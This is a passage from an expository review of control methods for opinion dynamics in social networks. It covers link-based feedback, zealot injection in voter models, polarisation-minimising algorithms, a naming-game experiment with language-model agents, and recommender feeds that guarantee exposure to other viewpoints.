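D is the width of the initial range of opinions, N is the number of people, and R is the confidence distance. The term d₁ is large when two neighbours who listen to many people have opinions almost too far apart to hear each other, and d₂ is large when someone who listens to many people starts very close to the target. The last term grows with N.

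This guarantee requires a much higher speed than the controller usually needs. In the example where Cleo listens to Eve, it requires a speed of about 46, although a speed of 1 is enough to keep Cleo above the target. In a simulation with 50 people, it required about 1,200, and a speed of 1 was again enough. But no finite speed works for every starting point. Someone who starts just below the target and listens only to people well above it can cross the target before the links weaken.

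### Measuring the mean is not enough

Gathering is slow because most people wait their turn. In the 50-person simulation, gathering took about 30 units of time to reach consensus. A control that minimised the cost function brought the same people together in under 10. It strengthened links that would draw people toward the target and weakened links that would carry them past it. It stopped acting at time 7.46, before everyone had agreed, because the calculation included how opinions would move afterwards. This control relies on complete knowledge of the network and its future, and it changes a great many links.

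Nugent and colleagues also tried a simple feedback rule. It measures the mean opinion, giving more weight to people whom others listen to more. When the mean is above the target, the rule strengthens everyone's links to people below the mean and weakens links to people above it. When the mean is below the target, it does the reverse. In 10,000 simulations where influence faded with distance but never reached zero, the population always converged on a single opinion. On a scale from −1 to 1, that opinion matched the target when the target was between about −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, the gap grew as the target became more extreme.

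The rule failed under bounded confidence. In one simulation, the mean opinion reached the target almost immediately, but the population stayed divided. The rule had no information about gaps between opinions or about who could still hear whom, so it could bring the mean to the target without preventing a split.

Feedback through links can work in other kinds of network. *Tempological Control of Network Dynamics* (2025) describes a method that switches between whole network layouts, choosing at each moment one that brings the system closer to its target from its current state. For opinions, Estrada and colleagues list two open problems, control with partial information and control that changes only a few links. In *Steering the dynamics by controlling the temporal interaction network* (2026), Tyloo computes controls for a randomly chosen subset of links, but in a general model without bounded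 confidence.

### What happens to the range of opinion

When this kind of control succeeds, no variance in opinion remains. As with direct control, the most diversity is lost where bounded confidence would otherwise have kept opinions in separate clusters.

Opinions converge because of the target, since the same control over links can also keep people apart. A controller that quickly fades every link keeps opinions almost where they are, but then nobody hears anyone. A controller could also create two camps by having Ben follow Ana to 0 while Dan and Eve follow Cleo to 1. The variance of the five opinions would then rise from 0.126 to 0.24, but the effective number of opinions would fall from five to two. No controller can widen the range from lowest to highest opinion in this model.

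To move people outside their existing range of opinions, a controller needs some other source of influence. Adding participants can do this only if their opinions lie outside that range. *Input-to-Output Stability and Consensus Control of Opinion Dynamics on Graph State-Space* (2026) simulates a population that has settled at about 0.3. The controller adds participants at regular intervals, all with the same opinion, to shift the consensus toward 0.8.

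Hostility also removes the limit that keeps opinions within their original range. In models with *signed* links, a friendly link draws a person toward someone's opinion and a hostile link draws them toward its opposite. If two people at 0.3 and 0.5 distrust each other, the first starts moving toward −0.5 and the second toward −0.3.

Priya and Tripathy (2025), in *Steering Opinion Dynamics in Signed Time-Varying Networks via External Control Input*, designed a decentralised controller for signed networks whose links keep changing. It acts on people's opinions without changing the links. One part of its input offsets the influence that other people would have on someone who had reached their target. The other part is feedback, applied only to a small influential group whose opinions reach everyone else directly or indirectly. In a simulation of eight people whose links alternated among five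 networks, feedback to three people brought all eight to their individual targets of −10, 0 or 10. The controller can therefore keep a population in disagreement, but it needs data on the current links at every moment and must keep acting indefinitely.

### Changing the majority without consensus

An election campaign needs only a majority. In *Rewiring the Majority*, Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) ask how many links a platform must add to move the median opinion across 0.5. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so people still disagree after the majority has changed sides.

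Finding the smallest set of links that does this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large network. Biondi and colleagues therefore use approximate methods. One method links people whose opinions are close to 0.5 to people firmly on the desired side, because a small change in the opinion of someone near the threshold can change the majority.

In a network of 1,224 political blogs, adding roughly 2,100 links, an increase of about 11%, was enough to change the majority. A Twitter network of 548 people needed a 27% increase, and a Reddit network that started close to the threshold needed 5%. Biondi and colleagues also tried acting on individuals, by making supporters fully stubborn and opponents as open to influence as possible. None of the versions they tested changed the majority among the blogs.

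These figures assume that everyone is equally open to influence and accepts every suggested link. When well-connected Twitter users were instead assumed to be more open to influence than others, no method of adding links succeeded, because supporters of the target view tended to be well connected and so were easily swayed themselves.

### Pairing language-model agents

Experiments with language models test pairing rules without an explicit equation for how agents influence each other. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had ten agents play a naming game for 200 rounds. Each round, every agent chose one of ten meaningless labels, and the controller decided which agents to pair. Paired agents earned a reward if their labels matched. Each agent's prompt contained the results of its last 0, 3 or 10 meetings,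 and the models themselves did not change.

The main experiments mixed four small models: TinyLlama-1.1B, Yi-1.5-6B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The controller could read the probability each agent gave each label. Its similarity rule paired two agents only if these probabilities had been close in the previous round, which is bounded confidence imposed by the controller. Other rules paired agents at random or brought different groups together.

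With no memory of past meetings, none of these mixed populations agreed on a label by the end, whatever the rule. With memory of 3 or 10 meetings, the results were:

| Pairing rule | Runs ending in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Similar agents only; others sit out | 21 of 126 |
| Same participants, random partners | 31 of 126 |
| Same number of pairs, participants and partners random | 78 of 126 |
| Everyone takes part, partners as similar as possible | 0 of 18 |
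| Agents from groups with different preferences | 14 of 18 |
| Agents whose last labels differed | 14 of 18 |

The similarity rule kept groups apart by leaving some agents without partners for long periods and matching the rest with agents who already agreed with them. The fourth row of the table isolates the effect of partner choice, because every agent took part in every round. The population still never agreed in that case.

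The outcome also depended on the model. In populations of only Qwen2.5-32B agents with memory, the similarity rule never produced agreement, while each of the other rules tested did so in all 18 runs. Populations of the smaller Qwen2.5-14B reached full agreement in all 72 comparable runs without the similarity rule, but later lost it in every run. TinyLlama populations sometimes agreed even under the similarity rule.

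Contact did not always get agents to change labels either. In one population of Yi, TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5, Yi agents often met agents from other model families that were using a different label, but they adopted the other agent's label no more than 3% of the time.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to people. The agents were told to coordinate and had no prior conviction about a meaningless label, whereas people get no reward for matching a stranger's politics. No platform can read its users' preferences as exactly as this controller read the agents', or erase their memories of earlier conversations. The rules also influenced only whether the agents agreed and did not aim for a particular label.

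Saab and Abdallah then replaced the labels with answers to multiple-choice questions, using groups of six Qwen2.5-7B agents. On 100 questions about which the model was especially uncertain, the whole group settled on the right answer in 14% of runs with random pairing, and on the same wrong answer in 28%. The similarity rule reduced these figures to 8% and 18%. Individual answers were correct 34% of the time with random pairing and 33% with the similarity rule, so the rule preserved disagreement with hardly any loss of accuracy.

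## Aiming for a spread of opinions instead of one opinion

A controller can also aim for a balance between two sides, or for a distribution that sets how many people hold each opinion. Aiming only for a balanced average does little to protect diversity, since a population can average one half when people are evenly divided, when everyone is in the middle, or when the whole group keeps swinging from one side to the other.

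### Adding zealots to an echo chamber

Vendeville, Guedj and Zhou (2020), in *Towards control of opinion diversity by introducing zealots*, use the voter model, in which people hold opinion 0 or 1 and copy random neighbours. They start with a group that has some zealots for opinion 0 and none for opinion 1. Such a group always ends up unanimous at 0, so they propose adding zealots for opinion 1. With z₀ and z₁ zealots on the two sides, the long-run average share of people holding opinion 1 is

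z₁ / (z₀ + z₁).

This is because each person copied their opinion from a neighbour, who had copied it from someone else, and after enough time every such chain leads back to a zealot. If the zealots are placed at random in the network, each of them is equally likely to be the source. Neither the free voters' starting opinions nor their number affects the long-run average.

A controller who wants an average of λ therefore needs

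z₁ = z₀ λ / (1 − λ).

Against 20 zealots for opinion 0, the controller needs 20 opposing zealots to reach a target of ½ and 180 to reach 0.9. Control is coarse when there are few zealots, so against just one, the controller can reach ½ or ⅔ but nothing between 0 and ½. Vendeville and colleagues call the target, λ, the level of diversity, but this is misleading above ½, because a group at 0.9 is as lopsided as a group at 0.1.

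The formula gives an average over random placements. Vendeville and colleagues tested the formula on simulated networks of 100 people, with 20 zealots for opinion 0 and 40 for opinion 1. For these networks, it predicts that 66.7 people will hold opinion 1. The long-run average of a single run typically differed from this prediction by 0.8% when everyone could copy everyone. The error was largest, at 4.7% or about three people, in a sparse network with a few very well-connected members.

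Position can matter more when there are only a few zealots. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007), Mobilia, Petersen and Redner found that two opposing zealots placed side by side largely cancel each other's influence, so the other voters lean toward consensus. A controller who can choose positions faces a harder problem. Miyauchi and colleagues describe a version for graded opinions, in which picking a limited number of leaders to bring the average as close as possible to a target is NP-hard.

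### The same average with more or less diversity

When everyone can copy everyone, the number of free voters with opinion 1 follows a *beta-binomial distribution* with parameters z₁ and z₀. For N free voters, the probability that k of them hold opinion 1 is

P(k) = C(N, k) × B(k + z₁, N − k + z₀) / B(z₁, z₀),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N, and B is the beta function. The formula comes from the fact that, in the long run, the group moves from k supporters to k + 1 as often as it moves back. A move up requires one of the N − k opponents to copy one of the k + z₁ people on the other side, so its rate is proportional to (N − k)(k + z₁). The move back has a rate proportional to (k + 1)(N − k − 1 + z₀).

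For 100 free voters and an average of one half, the number of zealots makes a large difference:

| | One zealot per side | Twenty per side |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the share with opinion 1 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Chance that at least 90 free voters agree | 22% | about one in a million |
| Chance that two free voters disagree | 33% | 49% |
| Time for an imbalance to shrink by 63% | 50 | 3.5 |

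With one zealot per side, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely. The group drifts slowly back and forth between near-unanimity for each opinion, so a survey on any given day could easily find hardly any diversity. With twenty zealots per side, the group maintains a lasting mixture of opinions.

*Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) reports a compatible result for voters who sometimes also change their minds spontaneously. Equal numbers of zealots, even one per side, always remove the pattern in which a group spends most of its time near one of the two extremes. But as the table shows, removing it does not keep the group near an even split.

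With z zealots on each side, the chance that two free voters disagree is z/(2z + 1), regardless of group size. Five zealots per side already give 45%, close to the maximum of 50%.

Under the injection rule, the controller counts the existing zealots once and then adds the calculated number, so the rule is not feedback control. If there are 10 zealots for opinion 0 but the controller counts 20, the average settles at ⅔ instead of ½. Measuring the average afterwards would reveal the mistake, but with few zealots the controller would have to watch for a long time. With one zealot per side, the group's average can stay far from ½ for dozens of updates per person even though the balance is correct. A controller who responds by adding zealots will upset that balance.

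The result also depends on people having only two opinions to choose from. Suppose instead that they hold graded opinions and average them, as in the DeGroot model, with the same zealots at 0 and 1. When everyone hears everyone, every free person settles at z₁/(z₀ + z₁). With equal numbers of zealots, the controller still hits the same target average, but every free person holds the opinion 0.5, so the variance among them is zero.

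### When people react against the zealots

Vendeville and colleagues also consider a *backfire effect*, in which opposing views harden people's existing beliefs. They assume that each added zealot for opinion 1 turns α free voters into zealots for opinion 0, with α below 1. The average becomes

z₁ / (z₀ + z₁ + αz₁),

and the number of zealots needed rises to

z₁ = λz₀ / (1 − λ − λα).

The average stays below 1/(1 + α) no matter how many zealots the controller adds. With α = 0.5 this ceiling is ⅔, so a target of 0.9 cannot be reached. With α = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.91, so 0.9 is possible in principle, but it takes 90 new zealots for every original one, instead of the 9 needed when α = 0.

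An even balance is always below the ceiling, but reaching it can leave far fewer people able to change their minds. Take 100 people, 20 of them zealots for opinion 0, and suppose the controller converts members instead of bringing in outsiders. Without backfire, 20 conversions are enough, and 60 people can still change their minds. With α = 0.5, the controller must convert 40 people, which turns another 20 into zealots for opinion 0. The group then has 40 zealots on each side and only 20 free voters. Its average is ½, as planned, but 60 of the original 80 free voters can no longer change their opinion. If the group had started with more than 25 zealots, there would not have been enough people to convert.

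The paper assumes α rather than estimating it from data. A large study of US Twitter users found more polarisation after exposure to opposing political views, but that does not show how many people would become immovable.

Evidence for the underlying model is limited too. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) applies a multi-party version to Twitter data from the 2017 French presidential election. It treats some users with known views as zealots and uses the network to infer which parties the others support. This tests whether the model can fill in missing opinions, not whether adding zealots would change people's opinions.

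Unopposed zealots always win in the voter model, but under other rules of influence the outcome can depend on how many there are. Colaiori and Castellano (2016), in *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation*, study models in which people can also be neutral. For each rule of interaction, they calculate a critical density of zealots above which diverse opinions cannot survive.

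A stable balance of opinions across a population does not guarantee that people meet the other side. Mobilia and his co-authors simulated 1,000 voters on a square grid, with five zealots for each opinion. Free voters changed their opinion at a rate of about 1/5, which in this model equals the share of a voter's neighbours who disagree. That share would be about ½ in a well-mixed population, but on the grid most voters were surrounded by people who agreed with them.

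### Less polarisation or more diverse exposure

Two groups of algorithms deal with this local pattern, and they use nearly the same formula for opposite purposes. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, start from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with a weight of 1 on each person's initial view sᵢ and a weight of wᵢⱼ on each neighbour's opinion. Once the expressed opinions zᵢ have settled, the objective is to minimise

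Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)² + Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²,

where z̄ is the mean opinion and the second sum runs over all links. The first term is polarisation, in the sense of variance multiplied by the number of people. The second is disagreement between neighbours.

Lowering one of the two terms can raise the other. Suppose three people have initial views of 0, 0 and 1, and a platform can recommend one link. If it connects the two who agree, nobody's opinion changes, disagreement is 0 and polarisation is 0.667. If it instead connects one of them to the third person, the opinions of the two connected people move to ⅓ and ⅔. Disagreement rises to 0.111, but polarisation falls to 0.222, so the total is half what it is with the first link.

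Musco and colleagues show how to find the best network for a given total weight of links, and the best way to reduce initial opinions within a budget. Both problems are convex, so a computer can find the overall optimum without getting stuck at a local one. Li and Zhao (2021), in *Evaluation and control of opinion polarization and disagreement*, point out that the network problem is no longer convex if the two terms have different weights.

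On a Reddit network, the optimal redesign reduced the total about 60,000-fold. Because polarisation is part of that total, expressed opinions must have become almost identical. People's initial views still differ in this model, so diversity disappears only from the opinions they express to each other.

Later methods make smaller changes. Miyauchi and colleagues describe algorithms that add a limited number of links, or that reweight feeds without changing whom people follow or how much total attention they have. Other methods handle unknown initial views, for example by asking a few people and inferring the rest from the network. One of these, by Cinus and co-authors, comes close to feedback control. It tries one network at a time, takes a noisy measurement of polarisation plus disagreement, and uses the result to choose the next network. People may reject contact with opponents, so Kishore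 and Satish connect those who disagree on one issue but agree on another.

Matakos and Gionis (2018), in *Tell me something my friends do not know*, instead try to maximise

Σ wᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

where sᵢ now stands for the political leaning of the content that person i sees, usually −1 or 1. This has the same form as Musco and colleagues' disagreement term, but it measures exposure, and higher is better. The controller has a budget for changing people's exposure from one side to the other. Matakos and Gionis prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within any fixed factor of the best one, unless P = NP. In practice, simple methods came close to the optimum on networks small enough to check.

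Changing the exposure of a few well-connected people has a large effect on this measure. In a network of 18,893 Twitter users who followed Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton in 2016, about 10% of links joined people with different exposure. Changing the exposure of 1% of users raised that share to 44%. But the measure assigns each person a single number, so changing someone's exposure means replacing one-sided content with content from only the opposite side. The person's neighbours then count as having more diverse surroundings, even if the person never passes on any of the new content.

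Aslay, Matakos and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing the diversity of exposure in a social network*, score each person by the distance between the most extreme leanings among their own view and every article they have seen. The controller chooses which articles to show to whom, up to a limit for each person, and people may then share them. Opposing articles raise the score more, but people are less likely to share them.

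For example, suppose a user at −0.5 has ten followers with the same view. An article at 1 adds 1.5 to the score of anyone who sees it, but each follower has only a 5% chance of receiving it, so the expected gain is 1.5 + 10 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 2.25. An article at 0 adds only 0.5 per person, but if each follower has a 50% chance of receiving it, the expected gain is 3, so the milder article is better. A weakness of the score is that it ignores proportions, so one opposing article among a hundred friendly ones counts as much as an even mixture.

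A ring of four people, each linked to two neighbours, shows where the two objectives differ. In the first column of results, −1 and 1 describe what people see. In the second, they are people's initial views, and the score is calculated from the opinions people express after influencing each other.

| Arrangement around the ring | Exposure diversity (higher is better) | Polarisation plus disagreement (lower is better) |
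|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 8 | 1.33 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row scores better than the first on both objectives, so mixing the two sides is better than separating them by either measure. But the last row, where everyone is the same, is the best possible result for Musco and colleagues' objective and the worst possible for Matakos and Gionis's. For an algorithm that minimises polarisation, contact between opponents is useful only because it brings their opinions closer.

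Contact therefore loses its value on that objective if people are stubborn. In the three-person example, suppose people weighted their initial view more than about 2.7 times as heavily as a new contact, while disagreement on the link still counted in full. Connecting opponents would then score worse than connecting the two people who already agreed. Exposure diversity would still be higher with the link between opponents, because it measures what people see, whether or not they change their minds.

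### Targets that describe a whole distribution

The simplest way to protect the spread of opinion is to include it in the target. In the kinetic model with constant noise, a controller that pushes everyone equally leaves the variance at σ²/2. If it also pushes each person away from the mean m by c(x − m), with c below 1, the variance settles at

V = σ² / (2(1 − c)).

For σ² = 0.04, setting c = 0.75 raises the variance from 0.02 to 0.08 without changing the mean. This controls the width of the distribution but not its shape, and it requires knowing each person's opinion.

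Containment control is an engineering method in which a few leaders guide a group that communicates only locally. Rastgoftar (2025), in *Containment Control Approach for Steering Opinion in a Social Network*, applies it to opinions, using stubborn agents with different opinions as the leaders. The opinions can cover several subjects at once. Every follower settles on a weighted average of the leaders' opinions and the followers' initial ones. If the leaders are at 0.2 and 0.8 and initial opinions carry no weight, a follower who is influenced three times as strongly by the first leader ends at 0.35. Giving followers different weights would spread their opinions between those of the leaders. If influence runs in layers from the leaders downward, opinions settle after as many steps as there are layers.

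The leaders express the distribution they want as a reward for each opinion. Followers see only the rewards that they and the people who influence them receive, and adjust their weights to raise the average. This makes the method decentralised, but unlike a quota, a reward does not limit how many people hold an opinion. If one opinion carries the highest reward, every follower has a reason to move toward it, even when enough people already hold it.

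Density control does set quotas. di Bernardo (2026), in *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations*, describes a feedback loop that estimates the current distribution of a population, compares it with a target distribution, and converts the difference into a movement for each individual. One version uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. It looks for the rule T that sends each position x to a new position T(x), produces the target distribution, and minimises

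∫ (x − T(x))² ρ(x) dx,

where ρ is the current density. Each individual then moves at a speed of (T(x) − x)/Δt. On a single scale the solution keeps everyone in order, so whoever is at the 30th percentile now goes to the 30th percentile of the target.

If the positions were opinions, the method could turn five people at −1 and five at 1 into two people at each of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The average squared movement would be 0.3, much less than the 1 needed to bring everyone to a consensus at 0. But of the five people who start at −1, two would stay, two would move to −0.5 and one would move to 0. The controller would have to choose who moves where, although all five start with the same opinion.

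di Bernardo's review reports no application to opinions. The uses it names are swarm robotics, traffic management and synthetic biology, and its experiments combine physical and virtual robots, up to 100 in total, which successfully followed target distributions with one or two peaks. A robot's position is easy to measure and the robot moves as instructed, whereas a platform has to estimate opinions and cannot set anyone's speed of persuasion. The review also covers control through leaders, which is closer to what a platform could do, and gives conditions for how many leaders a desired distribution requires.

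### A random sample of other people's opinions

Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab (2022), in *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge*, propose a method that needs no record of each person's view. At every moment, each person receives the average of a fresh random sample of opinions from the network. Opinions follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ tanh(αxⱼ) + D√n (sample meanᵢ − overall mean).

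The first term pulls opinions back toward 0, which is neutral. The second is the influence of the people someone currently interacts with, who mostly hold similar views. K is the strength of that influence, Aᵢⱼ is 1 when person j influences person i and 0 otherwise, and α now measures how controversial the issue is. The last term is the nudge, with sample size n and strength D.

In simulations with 1,000 people and samples of 30, opinions split into two camps without the nudge but formed a single peak around neutral with D = 3. The nudge could both prevent camps from forming and break up existing ones. Currin and colleagues obtained similar results in a second model, which combines bounded confidence with changing links.

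Simpler interventions failed to spread opinions out. Making people meet opponents more often left the camps in place or pushed everyone to the same side. Showing everyone the same random sample pulled the whole population toward that sample's average, so each person needs a different sample. A stronger nudge is not always better, since D = 5 increased the number of people with extreme opinions.

The nudge acts as noise that is strong when people's opinions are far apart and weakens as they come together. A sample mean is as likely to lie above the overall mean as below it, so on average the nudge pushes in neither direction. Its typical size is D times the standard deviation of opinions in the population, whatever the sample size, because the factor √n cancels the greater accuracy of larger samples. The platform still needs to know the overall mean, which it can get from a survey.

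This makes the method less intrusive than individual control, but it does not aim to preserve the range of opinion. Currin and colleagues say they want more dialogue and do not want to homogenise views, but they measure success by the distance between the two peaks, so a population unanimous at 0 would score perfectly. The pull toward neutral is also built into the model, so the simulations cannot show that real people would gather there.

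The formula assumes that people respond in an odd way. Suppose someone whose opinion is 1 sees a sample with an average of 0.1, while the overall mean is 0. The sample is far below the person's own opinion, yet the nudge is positive and pushes that opinion further up. A real reader might move toward the sample, ignore it or react against it. *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge* (2021), a preprint by Currin and co-authors, leaves experiments with real people to future work.

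## Recommendation feeds that mix in other views

A platform's recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts in a feed, already runs a feedback loop. It measures what people click, like and watch, updates its prediction of what they will engage with next, and shows them more of that. Its target is engagement, so any effect on opinions is a side effect. Control engineers have recently studied how far this loop moves opinions, and what a platform would give up by mixing in other views.

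Feeds measure people's preferences indirectly, through their behaviour. A common design uses past behaviour to learn a list of 20 to 100 numbers for each person and each post, combines the two lists into a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes two ways in which the feed's earlier choices distort this measurement. People can only click on posts they are shown, so a missing click may mean they never saw the post. They also pay most attention to the top of the list, so a post can get clicks because of its position alone.

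### One varied post in five

The paper's main example follows users who each have an opinion x between 0 and 1. Every post has a stance r on the same scale, and after each post the user's opinion becomes

x′ = (1 − a)x + a r,

where a is the strength of the post's influence. By default, the feed shows posts with r = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and posts with r = 0 to everyone else. One group starts between 0.5 and 0.7 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, so their averages are only 0.2 apart. With a = 0.1, someone at 0.6 moves to 0.64, then to 0.676, and reaches 0.98 after 30 posts. Someone at 0.4 falls to 0.02.

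The proposed remedy is to show, with probability ε, a post whose stance is random between 0 and 1 instead of the default post. A user who stays above 0.5 then sees an average stance of (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × ½ = 1 − ε/2, and the upper group's average opinion tends to the same value. The lower group's average tends to ε/2. At ε = 0.2, the two averages tend to 0.9 and 0.1, so a starting gap of 0.2 between them still grows to 0.8.

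De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users over 30 posts, in 200 trials, and found that more mixing lowers both polarisation and engagement. They assumed that engagement is proportional to x × r. On that assumption, the long-run trade-off for a = 0.1 is as follows, provided nobody crosses 0.5:

| Chance of a varied post (ε) | Group averages | Variance of opinions | Engagement, relative to no mixing |
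|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.16 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.07 | 63% |

The variance starts at 0.013, so even a feed with half random posts ends with five times the original variance. Such a feed also loses more than a third of its engagement. Some users cross 0.5, mostly early, while they are still close to it. Later crossings are rare at low ε, because a user at 0.9 would need at least six posts near 0 in quick succession.

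Most of the damage comes from the default rule, which shows people the most extreme content on their own side. A feed that matched each person's opinion exactly, with r = x, would leave every opinion where it was. Mixing random posts into that feed would pull everyone toward 0.5, and with a = 0.1 the variance would eventually fall from 0.013 to 0.004. Random posts can therefore hold two camps a little closer together or narrow a range of opinion that was otherwise stable, depending on what the feed showed before.

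The engagement formula, x × r, also gives a user at 0 no engagement with a post at 0, although the two match perfectly, and a feed that maximised it would show everyone posts at 1. If engagement in the lower group is instead proportional to (1 − x) × (1 − r), mixing reduces engagement more, and the last two percentages in the table fall to 81% and 56%.

### Engagement without agreement

The larger doubt is whether people engage only with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues call this idea a simplification and note that people also engage with content they find offensive or enraging. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a trial of redesigned feeds with real users, cites earlier findings that posts attract more engagement when they are sensationalist, moralising, toxic or hostile to the other side.

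*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports an experiment on the comments under social media posts. Comments made people more likely to expand a post, whatever the comments' stance, but opposing comments raised participation more than supportive ones did. One explanation given in the paper is that visible opposition prompts supporters of the post to speak up, so the result does not prove that people seek out views they dislike.

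If disagreement does attract engagement, a platform may lose less by mixing in other views than the table suggests. But a feed that selects the most engaging opposing post may select the most infuriating one, which would increase exposure diversity and could also worsen affective polarisation. Angry replies also distort the measurement of opinions. If a user at 0.9 replies furiously to a post at 0, a feed that treats replies as agreement will lower its estimate of that user's opinion.

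In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, Davidson and Ye (2025) separate some of these signals. Their simulated users can like a post, dislike it or do neither, and how long they watch it determines how far it shifts their opinions. The feed is based on past reactions, watching time and what is popular with other users. Populations that began near neutral were the most likely to polarise, while those already polarised did not become more so. Offering many different stances changed opinions little. When the feed offered only a few, adding a neutral stance reduced polarisation, as did promoting viral posts.

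### Guaranteeing a share of the feed

A feed can add variety by including posts that bring in another viewpoint but still suit the reader in other respects, such as subject or style. This works better than adding random posts, many of which will bore the reader. The platform sorts posts into groups by viewpoint and sets a minimum *exposure* for each group. A group's exposure is the number of its posts in someone's feed, with each post weighted by the chance that the person looks at its position.

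Suppose a user has two congenial posts, A and B, with predicted engagement of 0.9 and 0.8, and one opposing post, C, with 0.5. The user always looks at the first position, at the second 60% of the time, and at the third 40% of the time. The order A, B, C gives the most engagement, 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.58, but gives C an exposure of 0.4. If the platform requires 0.5, no single ranking achieves exactly that, but the platform can alternate between rankings.

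To find the best mixture, the platform chooses Pᵢₖ, the probability of putting post i in position k, so as to maximise

Σᵢ Σₖ Pᵢₖ qᵢ bₖ,

where qᵢ is the predicted engagement with post i and bₖ is the chance that the user looks at position k. Every post needs a position and every position needs a post, so each row and column of P must add up to 1. The exposure requirement adds one more condition for each viewpoint:

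Σₖ bₖ × (probability that position k holds a post from the group) ≥ the minimum.

All of these expressions are linear in P, so this is a *linear programme*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Searching through the rankings themselves would be hopeless, since 20 posts have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but P has only 400 entries. For the three posts, the solution is:

| Post | First | Second | Third |
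|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| C | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The platform must then turn these probabilities into rankings. If it filled each position independently, it would sometimes show B twice and C not at all. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) uses a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann, which guarantees that any such table is a weighted mixture of complete rankings. A computer finds a ranking that uses only nonzero entries, gives it a weight equal to the smallest of those entries, subtracts that weight from each of them, and repeats until every entry is zero. A table for n posts needs at most (n − 1)² + 1 rankings, or 362 for 20 posts. The platform shows each ranking with a probability equal to its weight. In this example, it shows A, B, C on half of all visits and A, C, B on the other half.

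This lowers engagement by 0.03 from the original 1.58. Shuffling the whole feed often enough to give C the same exposure would lower it by about 0.043. The linear programme's advantage grows when there are many opposing posts, because it picks the most engaging of them. This is also a weakness if engagement includes anger, because the programme may then pick posts that provoke it.

Speed limits how many posts the method can handle in practice. According to *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024), the time needed to split the table into rankings grows roughly as n⁵, where n is the number of posts, so doubling the posts makes this step take about 32 times as long. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) adapts the method to lists that show only the top few of many items, as a feed does.

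The platform must also apply the requirement to each user separately. De Pasquale and colleagues give a second version, intended to be fair to content creators, that averages exposure over all users. A platform could fully satisfy that version and still keep every user in a filter bubble, because it could give both sides equal exposure by showing left-wing posts only to left-wing users and right-wing posts only to right-wing users.

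### Catching up over many visits

The requirement need not hold on every visit. A platform can set a total for a longer period and correct itself as it goes, by adding a boost to the score of any viewpoint that has fallen behind:

boost = g × max(0, exposure due so far − exposure given so far),

where g is a number the platform chooses. Engineers call this *proportional control*. Suppose the opposing post in the example should have a total exposure of 50 over 100 visits, and g = 0.08. At first C stays in third place and falls behind by 0.1 per visit. After 38 visits it is 3.8 behind, so its boost is 0.304 and its score of 0.804 overtakes B's. From then on C alternates between second and third place, just as the linear programme recommends, without the platform having solved one.

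C never catches up, however, and ends 3.8 below its target of 50. With g = 0.8, it ends only 0.4 below. De Pasquale and colleagues show that the rule is a special case of a standard method for solving the long-run problem step by step. It also lets a platform show content when people want it most, for instance by showing more political posts during an election and fewer afterwards.

A feed can only mix in views that somebody is still publishing. In another example from the same paper, 200 users prefer one creator and 10 users prefer a second, whose work they rate at 0.9. A feed that maximises immediate engagement shows the second creator to only those 10 users, about 5% of the audience. Creators in this model tend to quit when they reach less than 10% of the audience. If the second creator quits, the 10 users are left with content they rate at 0.2.

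Guaranteeing every creator the same minimum audience would prevent this, but it would also make the feed promote a third creator whom almost nobody likes. The feed could instead set each creator's minimum audience in proportion to how much users value that creator's work. With the minimum set at half of that total value, the second creator gets about 30 people and the third at most one. But if the third creator were the only one expressing some viewpoint, this rule would let the viewpoint disappear.

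### One recommendation for a whole network

These designs treat users one at a time. Someone whose friends all agree may read a varied feed and still change very little, because the friends keep pulling the other way. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, therefore add the feed to the Friedkin-Johnsen model as an extra participant. It shows everyone the same item, as a television channel does, and opinions follow

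x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + S x(0).

Here u is the stance of the item, A holds the influence of users on each other, B the influence of the feed on each user, and S each person's attachment to their initial opinion. The feed's objective is to minimise the sum of (xᵢ − u)² over all users and rounds. Sprenger and colleagues use this objective because they assume that people engage most with what is closest to their own view. They also assume that the feed can measure everyone's opinion.

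They compare two controllers. The *model-free* one uses no information about the network and always shows an item at the users' current average opinion, which is the best choice for the present round. The other uses model predictive control, like the kinetic controllers described earlier, but plans 50 rounds ahead instead of one. It is given every influence in the network, so it can accept less engagement now to move opinions to where users will be easier to please.

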